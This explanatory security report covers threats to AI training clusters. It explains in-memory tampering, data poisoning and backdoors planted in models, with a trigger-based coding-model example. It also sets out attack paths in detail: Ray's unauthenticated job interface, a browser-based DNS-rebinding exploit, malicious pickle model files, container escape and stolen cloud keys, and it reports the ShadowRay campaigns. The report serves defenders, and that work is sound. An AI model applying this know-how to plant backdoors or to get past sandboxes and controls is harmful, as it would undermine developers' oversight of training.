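# Securing AI training clusters against in-memory tampering and data poisoning

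## What a training cluster keeps in memory and who could change it

A training cluster is a group of networked machines, usually with GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), that train one AI model together. Developers use clusters because a large model needs more memory and computation than a single machine can provide. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations report from a company that makes cluster-management software, describes a production cluster of 63 machines with 504 GPUs in total. It also cites Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which used up to 16,384 GPUs. The head node is the machine that coordinates the others. Workers are the machines and processes that each do a share of the computation, and a job is a program that someone submits to the cluster.

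During a training run, the model exists mainly as numbers in the cluster's memory, and these numbers change every few seconds. Anyone who can run code on the cluster may be able to alter them, the data or the training program without changing any stored file. Many security tools check only stored files, so they can miss such changes. Assessing a cluster's exposure therefore requires knowing what is in memory at each moment, how long it stays there and who can reach it.

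### One training step, from job to checkpoint

A small example cluster has a head node and two machines with four GPUs each. It runs one worker per GPU, for a total of eight. The cluster uses Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines, and PyTorch, a library for building and training models.

According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, when a developer submits a job, its driver process runs on the cluster's head node. The head node also runs the processes that the cluster needs only one copy of, such as the autoscaler, which adds and removes machines. Ray may also place ordinary work there, so users' code can run beside the processes that manage the cluster. Ray's training library then launches the workers, sets up PyTorch's distributed environment on each of them and runs the same training function on all of them. The developer writes this function, which typically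 contains the whole training loop, from loading the model and data to saving checkpoints.

Ray's data library reads training files in parallel and keeps the resulting blocks in the object store, the shared memory through which tasks pass data to one another. Each machine has its own store, and Ray's *Memory Management* gives the default size as 30% of available memory. Tasks read an object in place, without making a private copy. The job shuffles the examples and gives each worker a non-overlapping part of the dataset, called a shard. Developers can bypass the object store by using PyTorch's own data loader, which keeps batches in the ordinary memory of the worker processes.

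PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026), a design note that still describes version 1.4 of the code, explains how PyTorch handles training from here. Before the first step, worker 0, called "rank 0", sends its copy of the model to the others so that all eight replicas start out identical. In each step, a worker runs its batch forward through the model and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. It then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the loss. The eight workers have different gradients because they saw different examples. PyTorch sorts the gradients into buckets and, as each bucket fills, starts an all-reduce on it, which here averages the gradients across all workers and gives every worker the result.

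Each worker then runs the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates, on its own replica. The replicas stay identical because they start identical and receive the same averaged gradients at each step. The workers do not compare their parameters during the step.

The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can resume. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of pretraining, lists a checkpoint's contents as the parameters, the optimizer states and the seeds of the random number generators. Ray's introduction to its training library explains that, by convention, only the rank 0 worker writes the checkpoint. In the example, seven of the eight replicas are therefore never saved. This is sensible as long as all eight are identical, but if one of the seven differs, no checkpoint will directly record the difference.

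Ray decides where code runs and can supply it with data, while PyTorch averages the gradients and updates the parameters. Many clusters use something other than Ray. Lablup's cluster used the company's own scheduler, Sokovan, beneath training frameworks such as PyTorch, DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, and the machines still exchanged gradients by all-reduce.

### What exists at each stage, and how much of it

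| Stage | What exists | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job submission | Training code | Memory of the driver and worker processes | Until the job ends | Usually the source files; none of the code as it stands in memory |
| Data loading | Blocks and batches of examples | Object store or worker memory, then GPU memory | Until no task needs them | The original dataset; blocks only if Ray moves them to disk |
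| Forward pass | Activations (intermediate results) and the loss | GPU memory | Part of one step | None, apart from logged loss values |
| Backward pass and all-reduce | Gradients | GPU memory, communication buffers, the network | One step | None |
| Update | Parameters | GPU memory | Until the next update overwrites them | Only the version at each checkpoint |
| Update | Optimizer state | GPU memory | Until the next update overwrites it | Only the version at each checkpoint |
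| Checkpoint | Parameters, optimizer state, random seeds | Storage, sometimes the memory of other machines | Until someone deletes it | This is the stored copy |

Ray's *Object Spilling* qualifies the entry for blocks. By default, once the primary copies of objects take up 80% of the object store's capacity, Ray starts writing some of them to local disk or cloud storage, and reads them back when a task needs them. It deletes a spill file when no live object refers to it. Some batches therefore get a stored copy, but it is temporary and depends on memory pressure, so nobody auditing a run later can count on finding it.

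The quantities involved are large. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out a count that is still in use, for instance in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). It assumes mixed precision, in which the GPU does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers for speed but keeps 32-bit versions for the updates, where rounding would do more harm. It also assumes Adam, a popular optimizer that stores two running statistics for every parameter: an average of past gradients (the momentum) and an average of their squares (the variance). Each parameter then needs 2 bytes for its 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit "master" copy, 4 for the momentum and 4 for the variance. For a model with 7 billion parameters:

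7 billion × (2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 + 14 + 28 + 28 + 28 = 112 GB

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, gives the same 112 GB, or 140 GB if the software also keeps the gradients in 32-bit form. If the developer releases the finished model in 16-bit form, it takes up only 14 GB of this. The master copy and Adam's two averages take up 84 GB, and a person who inspects a released model never sees them.

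Activations come on top, and they depend on the length of the text in each batch. Hugging Face's formula is

L × s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h) bytes,

where L is the number of layers, s the sequence length in tokens, b the number of sequences, h the width of the model and a the number of attention heads. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads. One sequence of 2,048 tokens then takes about 31 GB, and one of 4,096 tokens about 104 GB. Actual use is often much lower, because most current frameworks discard some activations and compute them again when the backward pass needs them.

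An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, too little for a full 112 GB replica. Each B200 in Lablup's cluster has 192 GB and could hold one. Where the replica does not fit, or would waste memory, Rajbhandari and colleagues' method splits the parameters, gradients and optimizer state among the workers. Each worker would hold 14 GB if there were eight, or 1.75 GB if there were 64. The split also affects security. A defender with eight full replicas can compare a suspect one with the other seven, but after a complete split each piece exists on only one worker, so there is no other copy to compare it with.

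Workers also exchange gradients with each other. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the traffic for the common ring form of all-reduce: each of N workers sends and receives 2 × (N − 1) / N times the size of the data. With eight workers and 14 GB of gradients, each worker sends 24.5 GB and receives 24.5 GB at every step. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, warns that the distributed package sends its messages unencrypted.

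### Between two checkpoints

Write S(t) for the parameters and optimizer state after step t, and g(t) for the averaged gradient that the workers compute from it. The optimizer is a fixed rule U that gives the next state:

S(t+1) = U(S(t), g(t))

If the job saves S(0) and then nothing until S(256), the states S(1) to S(255) exist only in GPU memory, each until the next one overwrites it. The 256 gradients computed between the two checkpoints are gone too. A 256-step interval is realistic. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that saving every 30 minutes during the training of Llama 3 405B would have meant between 256 and 512 steps between checkpoints. Lablup's cluster had 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, or about one every two and a half hours.

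If an attacker alters a few parameters in S(100), the rule U takes the altered state as its input, so the change carries into S(101) and every later state, although training may strengthen it or gradually remove it. At step 256 the job saves the result as an ordinary checkpoint. The file is expected to differ from the previous one after 256 updates, and comparing the two files can't separate the attacker's changes from those made by training.

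If the run fails at step 200, it resumes from S(0), and the alteration disappears along with any trace it left in memory. Such failures are common on large clusters. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore has to get the change into a checkpoint or make it again after each restart.

Some newer designs shorten the time between checkpoints. Gemini, which Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, copies checkpoints to the memory of other machines in the cluster, which is faster than writing to disk but leaves no copy there. Their own system, Checkmate, copies the averaged gradients from the network to separate machines, which apply the same updates to a shadow copy of the model, so an up-to-date copy exists after every step. The prototype used 12 training machines and 4 shadow machines. Checkmate is meant for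 recovering from hardware failure, and it would apply a falsified gradient to the shadow copy like any other. But a change made directly to the parameters on a GPU would not reach the shadow copy at first.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and in-memory attacks

Three terms for attacks on training overlap. Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might write sound code except when the prompt mentions a particular company. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the model's parameters. An in-memory attack changes data, code or parameters in a running system without altering the stored copies. The term describes where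 the change happens, whatever its purpose, so swapping the labels in a loaded batch is both data poisoning and an in-memory attack.

An attacker can poison training data without access to the developer's machines by editing a web page that the developer's crawler later collects. But a filter may drop the page, and the attacker cannot choose when or how often the model trains on it. An attacker with access to the cluster has far more control over the data, down to the individual batch.

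Data poisoning and in-memory tampering also leave different evidence. Text from a poisoned web page stays in the stored dataset, where a later search may find it, and retraining on the same files brings the problem back. If an attacker instead altered the batches after they were loaded into memory, the stored dataset is clean, and retraining on it without interference would produce a model without the planted behaviour. An intruder could also edit the dataset files on the cluster's own storage. This is data poisoning rather than an in-memory attack, even though it happens inside the cluster, and comparing the files with trusted fingerprints taken before the edit can reveal it.

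Wei and Liu (2024) write in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* that encryption protects data well in storage and in transit over a network, but that data in use normally lies unencrypted in memory, exposed to compromised applications, firmware, operating systems and hypervisors (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). Their survey deals mostly with federated learning, in which separate organisations or devices train on their own data and share only the updates. But the point applies equally to a cluster in a single data centre, because it concerns ordinary computer memory.

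### Four attackers and what they can reach

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi et al., 2026) divides attackers into external and internal ones. For a training cluster, the internal group is too broad to be very useful, because a student with an account on a shared machine and a technician who controls the firmware have access to very different parts of the system. Dividing attackers by what they can access gives four types.

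An outsider on the network can send traffic to the cluster's machines but has no account on them. If the outsider can't reach any of the cluster's services, they can't read or change anything in the table above. If the ports of Ray or PyTorch's distributed package are open, the outsider may be able to run code and so gain most of a legitimate user's access. Someone who can intercept traffic between workers could also read or alter gradients during an all-reduce. Dang and colleagues note that all-reduce still needs authenticated members and secure transport, even though it has no central server.

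Another user of the same cluster has an account and runs their own jobs, but is not authorized to touch anyone else's. How much this person can reach depends on how the operator has separated the workloads. The two users' jobs may share a head node, an object store and a machine's memory, and Ray's *Security* states that Ray does not try to isolate jobs from each other. On a cluster with weak separation, the other user could reach the batches in the object store and perhaps the worker processes, while strong separation might limit them to the shared storage and the network.

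An insider with job rights can submit or change the training job. The attacker does not need to break in, because the job's code already has access to the batches, loss, gradients, parameters and optimizer state. Someone who steals the insider's password has the same access, as does the author of a malicious software package that the job imports. Isolating users from one another does not stop these attacks, because the harmful code runs inside the job that the isolation is meant to protect.

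Someone who controls the hardware or its management works below the operating system. This could be an employee of the cloud provider, a technician in the data centre, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor or the small management computer on a server's main board. They can in principle read and change any memory on the machine, including the monitoring software's, unless confidential computing (hardware that isolates or encrypts a workload's memory) prevents it.

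## How attackers get code running on a cluster

Unless they control the hardware or can intercept the traffic between workers, attackers who want to change a training run must first get code running on the cluster. It can arrive in two ways. A service on the cluster may accept it over the network, or the cluster may fetch it, for example inside a software package or a model file. A defender can list the paths in five steps:

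1. List every service that accepts network connections on the head node and the workers, and note what it does with the messages it receives.
2. For each service, list the machines that can connect to it, including laptops, notebook servers and other cloud machines on the same private network.
3. List everything that a job loads: source code, packages, container images, startup scripts, datasets, checkpoints and pretrained models. Note who can change each one.
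4. List the accounts, keys and tokens that can submit jobs, start machines or change anything from step 3, and find out where people keep copies of them.
5. Assume that an attacker has code running at the end of one of these paths. List what that code could reach, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new machine or account until a round adds nothing.

Each entry should state what the attacker needs beforehand, such as a connection to a port (a numbered entry point for network traffic), a stolen key or write access to a code repository.

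### Why Ray runs any code it receives

Ray is designed to run users' code on other machines and, according to its security documentation, does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system). Anyone who can connect to one of the services below can therefore run their own programs on the cluster over the network (remote code execution), unless the operator has added a login.

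Ray's Jobs interface runs any operating-system command submitted to it, though the command usually starts a training script. Bishop Fox (2023), a security consultancy, reported that Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 accepted these submissions without a login, and demonstrated this with a job that read out a system file.

Ray Client lets a Python session on a developer's laptop run functions on a remote cluster. It listens on port 10001 by default, and Bishop Fox ran code through it in much the same way. Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, reported a variant that affects a third interface, on port 52365. An inventory should therefore start from the open ports, since a list of well-known services may be incomplete.

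Developers monitor the cluster on a web page called the dashboard. It shares port 8265 with the Jobs interface, so a team that opens the port to let colleagues look at graphs also lets them submit jobs. Bishop Fox described two further bugs in the dashboard. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says it fixed them in version 2.8.1. One let an attacker make the dashboard fetch any web address, including that of the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. The other let an attacker read files on the machine, including the private key that Ray used to log in to the rest of the cluster.

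Attackers can also run code through Ray's internal messages, which are easier to overlook. Ray sends many Python objects between processes with cloudpickle, an extension of Python's pickle format. A pickle is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can name a function to call and the arguments to give it. Python carries out these instructions as it reads the pickle, so inspecting the finished object is too late to stop them. Security researchers call this unsafe deserialization, where "deserialization" means converting stored or transmitted bytes back into objects. An attacker only needs to get a malicious pickle to a process that will load it. Ray can encrypt the traffic between its components, but its documentation warns that encryption does not replace an isolated network.

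Bishop Fox's cloud demonstration shows why the fifth step of the procedure is necessary. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines had full rights over the account's virtual machines and file storage by default. Bishop Fox reached the dashboard through an open port on the cluster and used it to obtain the machines' credentials. With these, it changed the startup configuration of another existing virtual machine in the same account and had administrator access to that machine once it booted.

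### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

CVE-2023-48022, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers the missing login on Ray's job submission. Bishop Fox notified Anyscale of the problem in August 2023 and rated it critical.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's lack of authentication is not a vulnerability, or even a bug. Ray's purpose is to run code remotely, so anyone allowed to send requests to its dashboard is already allowed to run code. On this view, the security boundary surrounds the whole cluster, and the operator has to keep untrusted machines outside it. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it and neglect to keep untrusted machines out. It still promised to add authentication as an extra layer, and did so almost two years later as an option in Ray 2.52.0. The entry in the US government's vulnerability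 database, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is labeled "Disputed".

Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running applications, argues that many development teams and most static scanning tools (which inspect software without running it) ignored the flaw because it was labeled disputed. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* also calls it a flaw, but attributes it to insufficient input validation. That seems wrong, because the interface accepts arbitrary commands by design, and a job submitted by an attacker can be as well-formed as one submitted by a developer. Bishop Fox classifies the flaw as missing authentication, which fits better.

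Anyscale's reasoning holds for a cluster that only trusted people and machines can reach, but many operators have exposed theirs to the internet. BeyondMachines reports that researchers found more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet during the second ShadowRay attack campaign, up from a few thousand during the first. The count does not show how many were training clusters or held anything valuable, but it suggests that a warning in the documentation was not enough.

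A closed network also provides less protection than it seems to. Bishop Fox found no way to give users different permissions in Ray, such as read-only access to the dashboard, even with the optional certificate-based login turned on. An attacker who infects a laptop on the right network therefore has the same access as the cluster's chief engineer. Saglam writes on Anyscale's blog that every host and service inside the network boundary is in effect authorized to submit work (*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, 2026).

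Oligo is right that attackers used the flaw while its status was in dispute. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The complaint about scanners may be less valid today, since OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages, now lists the flaw as *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2*. But a scanner that only compares version numbers still cannot determine whether a cluster is exposed, because even a new version is exposed if it has an open port and no login, and attackers may be unable to reach an old one on an isolated network.

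Testing the ports is more informative. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) describes a port-testing tool that Anyscale released in March 2024. By default, its script contacts an Anyscale server to help determine whether any ports are unexpectedly open. A test from the internet would miss a dashboard that is open only to people on the office network, so the operator has to repeat the test from inside that network.

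The critics have the better case on authentication, because operators make mistakes with networks, and without a login a single mistake can expose the whole cluster. Anyscale was right that a login can't replace the network boundary, since it doesn't stop a malicious package or a dishonest colleague. But the company has moved towards the critics' view. Saglam recommends token authentication for development as well as production, and says that Anyscale is working to make it the default.

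### CVE-2025-62593: an attack through the browser

Attackers can exploit the second flaw even if the cluster is not exposed. The attack begins when a developer who is running Ray on a laptop opens a malicious web page, or an ordinary page that carries a malicious advertisement. Even if Ray's dashboard listens only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach, the browser can connect because it runs on the same laptop.

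Ray's developers had anticipated this and made Ray refuse any job submission whose User-Agent header, which identifies the program sending a request, began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. In a code comment, they called this check "very weak" but assumed that a script on a web page couldn't change the header. The standard for web requests allows scripts to change it, as do Firefox and Safari. A bug in Chrome prevents the change, so Chrome users were safe from this attack.

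Changing the header was not enough, because browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from freely exchanging data with any origin (a combination of protocol, hostname and port) other than its own. This policy would normally block a script from the attacker's website from submitting a job to the laptop's dashboard.

The attacker gets around the rule with DNS rebinding. DNS translates hostnames into network addresses, and the owner of a hostname decides which address it gives. The attacker's hostname first points to the attacker's server, and the browser loads the page and its script from there. The attacker then changes the DNS answer to the loopback address. The hostname and port are still the same, so the browser treats the dashboard on the laptop as part of the attacker's website and lets the script communicate with it. The script sends a job with an altered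 User-Agent header, and Ray runs the attacker's command on the developer's machine.

OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the public advisory, credits a researcher at Oligo with the idea for the header bypass and another, then at the security company Socket, with the DNS rebinding step and the full demonstration. The second researcher got the attack to work several times on macOS over home networks around Seattle, and warned that it might take a few tries. Some corporate networks block DNS rebinding, though he thought few did. The advisory also explains that the browser can relay the attack to Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network. The "controlled network" of the earlier dispute does not protect these clusters, because the browser is already inside it.

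Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the header check with proper controls on where a browser request comes from. The optional token authentication in the same release would also stop the attack, since the script cannot read or guess the token. NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* lists GitHub's severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

Two days after the release, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, knew of no attacks. It judged that a demonstration existed and that attackers could not automate the exploit, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025). On 17 August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop running it. Saglam calls the listing accurate and says that upgrading fully fixes this flaw.

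The evidence for a link to RondoDox is much weaker. RondoDox is a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control, used mainly to flood other systems with traffic. Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* analyses its traffic to honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) run by the security company Bitsight. He found attempts to exploit 174 vulnerabilities between May 2025 and February 2026. He dates the first attempt on CVE-2025-62593 to 24 November 2025, and says it could precede the CVE entry by two days because a demonstration had already been published.

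The RondoDox botnet tried to exploit the flaw, but the attempts Godinho recorded would have failed because their User-Agent header began with "Mozilla", which Ray's check rejects. The operators had made similar mistakes with other exploits. In early January 2026, Godinho saw the botnet reduce the number of vulnerabilities it used from about 40 to two, neither of them in Ray. His data contain no case of RondoDox taking over a machine through Ray. They end on 16 February, six months before CISA's listing, so they cannot show which attacks CISA had in mind.

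### The same trust in other software

PyTorch's distributed package sends unencrypted messages and, like Ray, is suited only to a network where the operator trusts every machine. The ports it opens therefore belong in the inventory next to Ray's, and on a cluster without Ray they may be an attacker's main way in. They matter mostly for training. Many companies use Ray for both training and serving (running a finished model to answer users' requests), so its interfaces matter for both.

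Unsafe deserialization also affects model files, many of which are pickles and can run code when loaded. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins of IBM's simulated-attack team X-Force Red, demonstrates this on Amazon SageMaker and Azure ML, two cloud services for building models. Hawkins downloaded a stored model, replaced its pickle file with one that would connect back to him, and uploaded the result. When the service deployed the model, he got a command line on the machine that served it.

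Hawkins's demonstration on SageMaker required stolen credentials with write access to the file storage, but only read access to SageMaker itself. Write access to a storage folder lets an attacker run code on any machine that loads pickles from it, though an operator might regard it as a minor permission. The demonstration ran code on a serving machine, but Hawkins notes that the file would also run in a training environment. A training job that starts from a pretrained model, or resumes from a pickled checkpoint, is open to the same attack.

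### Indirect routes to a training job

Attackers can also reach a training job without connecting to any of the cluster's own services. In most of Hawkins's scenarios, they start with stolen credentials. His team has carried out these attacks for clients, which shows that they work in real companies but not how often criminals use them.

In one of the scenarios, the attacker takes over a data scientist's workstation and uses the credentials found there to log in to Azure ML. The attacker then opens a notebook, a web page in which data scientists write and run code, and finds the password for another server in plain text. That server runs the model-tracking software MLflow and stores the company's models. Notebooks therefore belong in the inventory both as places where code runs and as places where people leave passwords.

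In another attack, the attacker finds an access token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and edits a file that belongs to a training project. Many companies' training systems automatically fetch and run the latest code, so the next run gives the attacker a command line on the training machine. The environment variables there (settings that programs read when they start) often contain credentials for other systems. A firewall around the cluster does not stop this attack, because the cluster itself fetches the code.

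Attackers can also start with AWS keys that someone has left in a public GitHub account. If the keys give full rights over SageMaker, the attacker can stop a notebook machine, attach a startup script and start it again. The script runs as root, with unlimited rights on the machine.

In managed training services, the cloud provider runs the machines and the customer supplies only the job, which can have more rights than the user who submitted it. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes a case in Google's Vertex AI, which Google has since fixed. The security company's researchers used an account with permission to create custom training jobs and submitted one that gave them a command line. The job ran under an identity that belonged to the service and could read, create and delete all the storage in the customer's project. A user with one narrow permission could therefore reach all the project's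 data through a job. The same problem can arise on any cluster where jobs run with more rights than the people who submit them.

The researchers also deployed a model that they had altered to run their own code, and used the machine serving it to copy the other models deployed in the same project.

To get in through a software package, an attacker needs control of one package that the job installs, either directly or as a dependency of another package. Stealing a maintainer's password may be enough, especially if the job always installs the newest version. A container image, the bundle of files used to start a job's isolated environment, carries the same risk if an outsider can replace it.

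An attacker who already has code running in a container can sometimes escape to the host machine. Containers on a machine normally share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can allow an escape. So can a flaw in the container software, or an operator giving the container too many privileges. The attacker can then reach the host's other containers, which may belong to other people's jobs. However, attackers often don't need to escape. In the second Vertex AI attack, the researchers could not create containers on the machine, but the account attached to their own container had enough rights to download the models from outside.

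### A worked inventory for a small team

Suppose five people share the eight-GPU example cluster, which they rent from a cloud provider. It runs Ray 2.51.2. The team opened the dashboard and Ray Client to the office network for convenience. Everyone also runs Ray on a laptop for tests, and the team shares a notebook server. A nightly job runs the newest code from the team's repository with the newest versions of its packages. The first run began from a public pretrained model, and later runs resume from checkpoints in cloud storage. The model and the checkpoints are pickle files.

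The first four steps, and the part of step 5 that concerns code inside a container, give this table:

| Path | What the attacker needs first | Where the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard and Jobs interface | A connection from the office network | Head node, then any worker |
| Ray Client | A connection from the office network | Any machine in the cluster |
| Ray's internal ports and PyTorch's distributed ports | A connection to the cluster's private network | The machine that receives the message |
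| A developer's browser | A visit to a malicious page in Firefox or Safari | The laptop, or the cluster by way of the browser |
| Notebook server | A colleague's password or an open session | Notebook server |
| Code repository | An account or token that can change the code | Every machine in the nightly job |
| Python packages | Control of one package that the job installs | Every machine in the nightly job |
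| Container image | Write access to the place where the team stores images | Every machine that starts the image |
| Pretrained model | Control of the public files before the team downloads them | The workers that load the model |
| Checkpoint | Write access to the cloud storage | The workers that resume from it |
| Cloud account | A key that can start machines or change their startup scripts | A new or restarted machine |
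| Container escape | Code in a container, and a flaw or excessive privileges | The host machine |

Only the first three rows describe direct connections to the cluster. If the team closed those ports to the office, attackers could still use the methods in the remaining rows, which make up most of the table.

The notebook server is on the office network, so code that runs on it can submit jobs through the dashboard without another password. Anyone with a notebook password can therefore run code on the cluster. The nightly job runs with a cloud key that can start machines, and anyone who can change the code in the repository can add a line that copies the key.

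The next round starts from the cloud storage, where the team notices a machine that was not on its list. It is the web server for a public demonstration of the model that a colleague set up. The server downloads the latest checkpoint from the storage every morning, which requires only read access, but the colleague gave it the same key as the training job, which can also write. An attacker who broke into the server could replace the latest checkpoint with a malicious pickle, which the training job would run when it next resumed. This is the only path the team has found that begins with a service open to the whole internet, so the team should close it first.

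## What recorded attacks on clusters did

In the attacks on Ray clusters that security researchers have described publicly, the intruders mostly mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and keys. They often also had enough access to change a model in training. Several press reports claimed that they did so, which the published evidence neither supports nor rules out.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

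Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* is the original account of the campaign. The attackers got in by submitting jobs to Ray, which required no login (CVE-2023-48022), on clusters whose dashboards were open to the internet. Some of the jobs only made the machine look up a hostname the attackers monitored. From the lookup, the attackers learned the machine's address and confirmed that it would run their commands.

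Ray's dashboard keeps a history of jobs, and Oligo found many of the attackers' commands in it. The attackers had read the file of password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack) and opened reverse shells. In a reverse shell, the victim's machine connects out to the attacker, who can then run commands on it, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The attackers also downloaded a program meant to give them root access and installed several kinds of cryptocurrency miner, some of which ran only in memory.

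The oldest reverse shell that Oligo found dated from 5 September 2023, and the first miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Oligo published its findings in late March, so the "seven months" in many headlines is the age of the oldest trace. Attackers had controlled some machines for that long, but they may have been in many others for only a few weeks.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the damage. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a mining pool, where miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, but this is a poor guide to what the victims lost.

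Oligo's post mixes what the attackers did with what they could have done. The table separates the two:

| What the attackers could reach | Use that Oligo documented | What the access would also have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and GPUs | Mining | Slowing or stopping the owner's jobs |
| Password hashes | Attackers read them | Logging in elsewhere after cracking them |
| Database passwords | None | Copying, changing or encrypting the databases |
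| Private login keys | None | Taking over more machines |
| Hugging Face tokens | None | Replacing models that the company shares through the site |
| AI jobs in progress | None | Copying or altering the models |

### The claim that attackers altered models

Oligo wrote that the intruders had compromised production AI workloads, so "an attacker could affect an AI model's integrity or accuracy" and infect models during training. Its post gives no example of this happening, such as altered parameters, poisoned batches or suspicious model outputs. The signs of compromise it lists are network addresses, mining accounts and malicious files.

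Coverage soon omitted the "could". *Thousands of servers hacked in ongoing attack targeting Ray AI framework* (l33tdawg, 2024), an excerpt from an Ars Technica article, said that the attacks "have led to the tampering of AI models". Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* mentioned "manipulated models". R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* said that the incident had allowed attackers to corrupt models, which could mean that they did so or only that they had the opportunity.

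The claim then entered OECD's database of AI incidents, where *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), an entry for the Ars Technica article, lists the corruption of AI models among the harms. None of the four sources offers evidence beyond Oligo's post, so they don't independently confirm the claim. MITRE ATT&CK, which also relies on Oligo, lists ten techniques the attackers used, none of which involves changing a model.

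However, Oligo's evidence can't rule out tampering with the models. A job history may record that someone opened a reverse shell but not what they typed into it. Oligo also doesn't describe comparing any victim's model with a trusted copy. The owner of one of these clusters would have had good reason to distrust models trained on it during the intrusion, even without evidence of tampering.

### ShadowRay 2.0

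Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attribute it to new attackers who called themselves IronErn440, and think it could have begun in September 2024. Both work for Oligo, so they have a commercial interest, but they support much of their account with the attackers' scripts and with screenshots from compromised clusters.

The attackers again began with test jobs that made vulnerable clusters contact them. When a later job failed, they could read Ray's error messages in the job logs and correct their program. They then used Ray's scheduler to spread the malware without needing any further vulnerability or password. A job got a list of running machines from Ray and started the malware on each one, using an ordinary scheduling option that ties a task to a chosen machine.

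Another program counted the cluster's resources and submitted a mining job that asked for 60% of them. The processors it received could run at full speed. One screenshot shows a cluster of more than a thousand machines with about 60% of it running at 100% CPU. An administrator who looked only at the cluster's average CPU use might have seen nothing unusual, since a busy cluster can easily reach 60%.

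The attackers also disguised their programs as parts of the operating system. A scheduled task downloaded the current version of the malware every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where developers store code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but by 10 November they had moved to GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. The campaign was still active when Oligo published its report on 18 November. The best evidence of how long individual clusters were compromised is a reverse shell that had been open for 22 hours.

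The evidence on GPU use is less clear. On a cluster with Nvidia A100 GPUs, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw 23.9 GB of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU utilization. They conclude that a miner was running in a separate process and that the dashboard missed its activity. But an idle model loaded in GPU memory could produce the same readings, so they don't prove that anyone was mining. The second wave provides better evidence, because the attackers' program checked whether a machine had a GPU and used a miner designed for one. A reading of 0% on Ray's dashboard doesn't rule out a miner on the GPU.

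Mining can disrupt training even if the attacker has no interest in the model. Workers have to wait for each other at every all-reduce, so a miner that slows one machine can hold up all the others. The attackers' scripts could also damage training more directly, because they tried to get rid of rival miners by searching for programs with certain names or any process that used more than 25% of the CPU. A worker preparing training data could easily exceed this limit. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that competing criminal groups often stopped legitimate workloads, but they don't identify a training run that failed as a result.

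The attackers stole MySQL credentials from a Ray job's settings and configuration files. The credentials gave full control of a live application's database. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found cloud credentials and other security tokens on the machines, but don't show that the attackers used them. In at least one case, the attackers added their own login key to the root account. Root access is usually enough for an in-memory attack on a training process.

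One server was connected to a network folder that held a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. According to the screenshot's caption, the archive would expand to petabytes. That implies a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to 1, which is hard to believe, especially for trained parameters, which compress poorly. The attackers could reach the archive, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't show that anyone copied or changed it. The Next Web nevertheless wrote in 2026 that compromised systems had been mined for "whole repositories of source code and models", and a later account of the first campaign also reported exposure as harm.

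The attackers also used the clusters to look for new victims and to attack websites by tying up their connections. The computing power alone was valuable. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the annual rental price of one large cluster at more than $3 million in one place and $4 million in another.

### How many Ray servers are exposed

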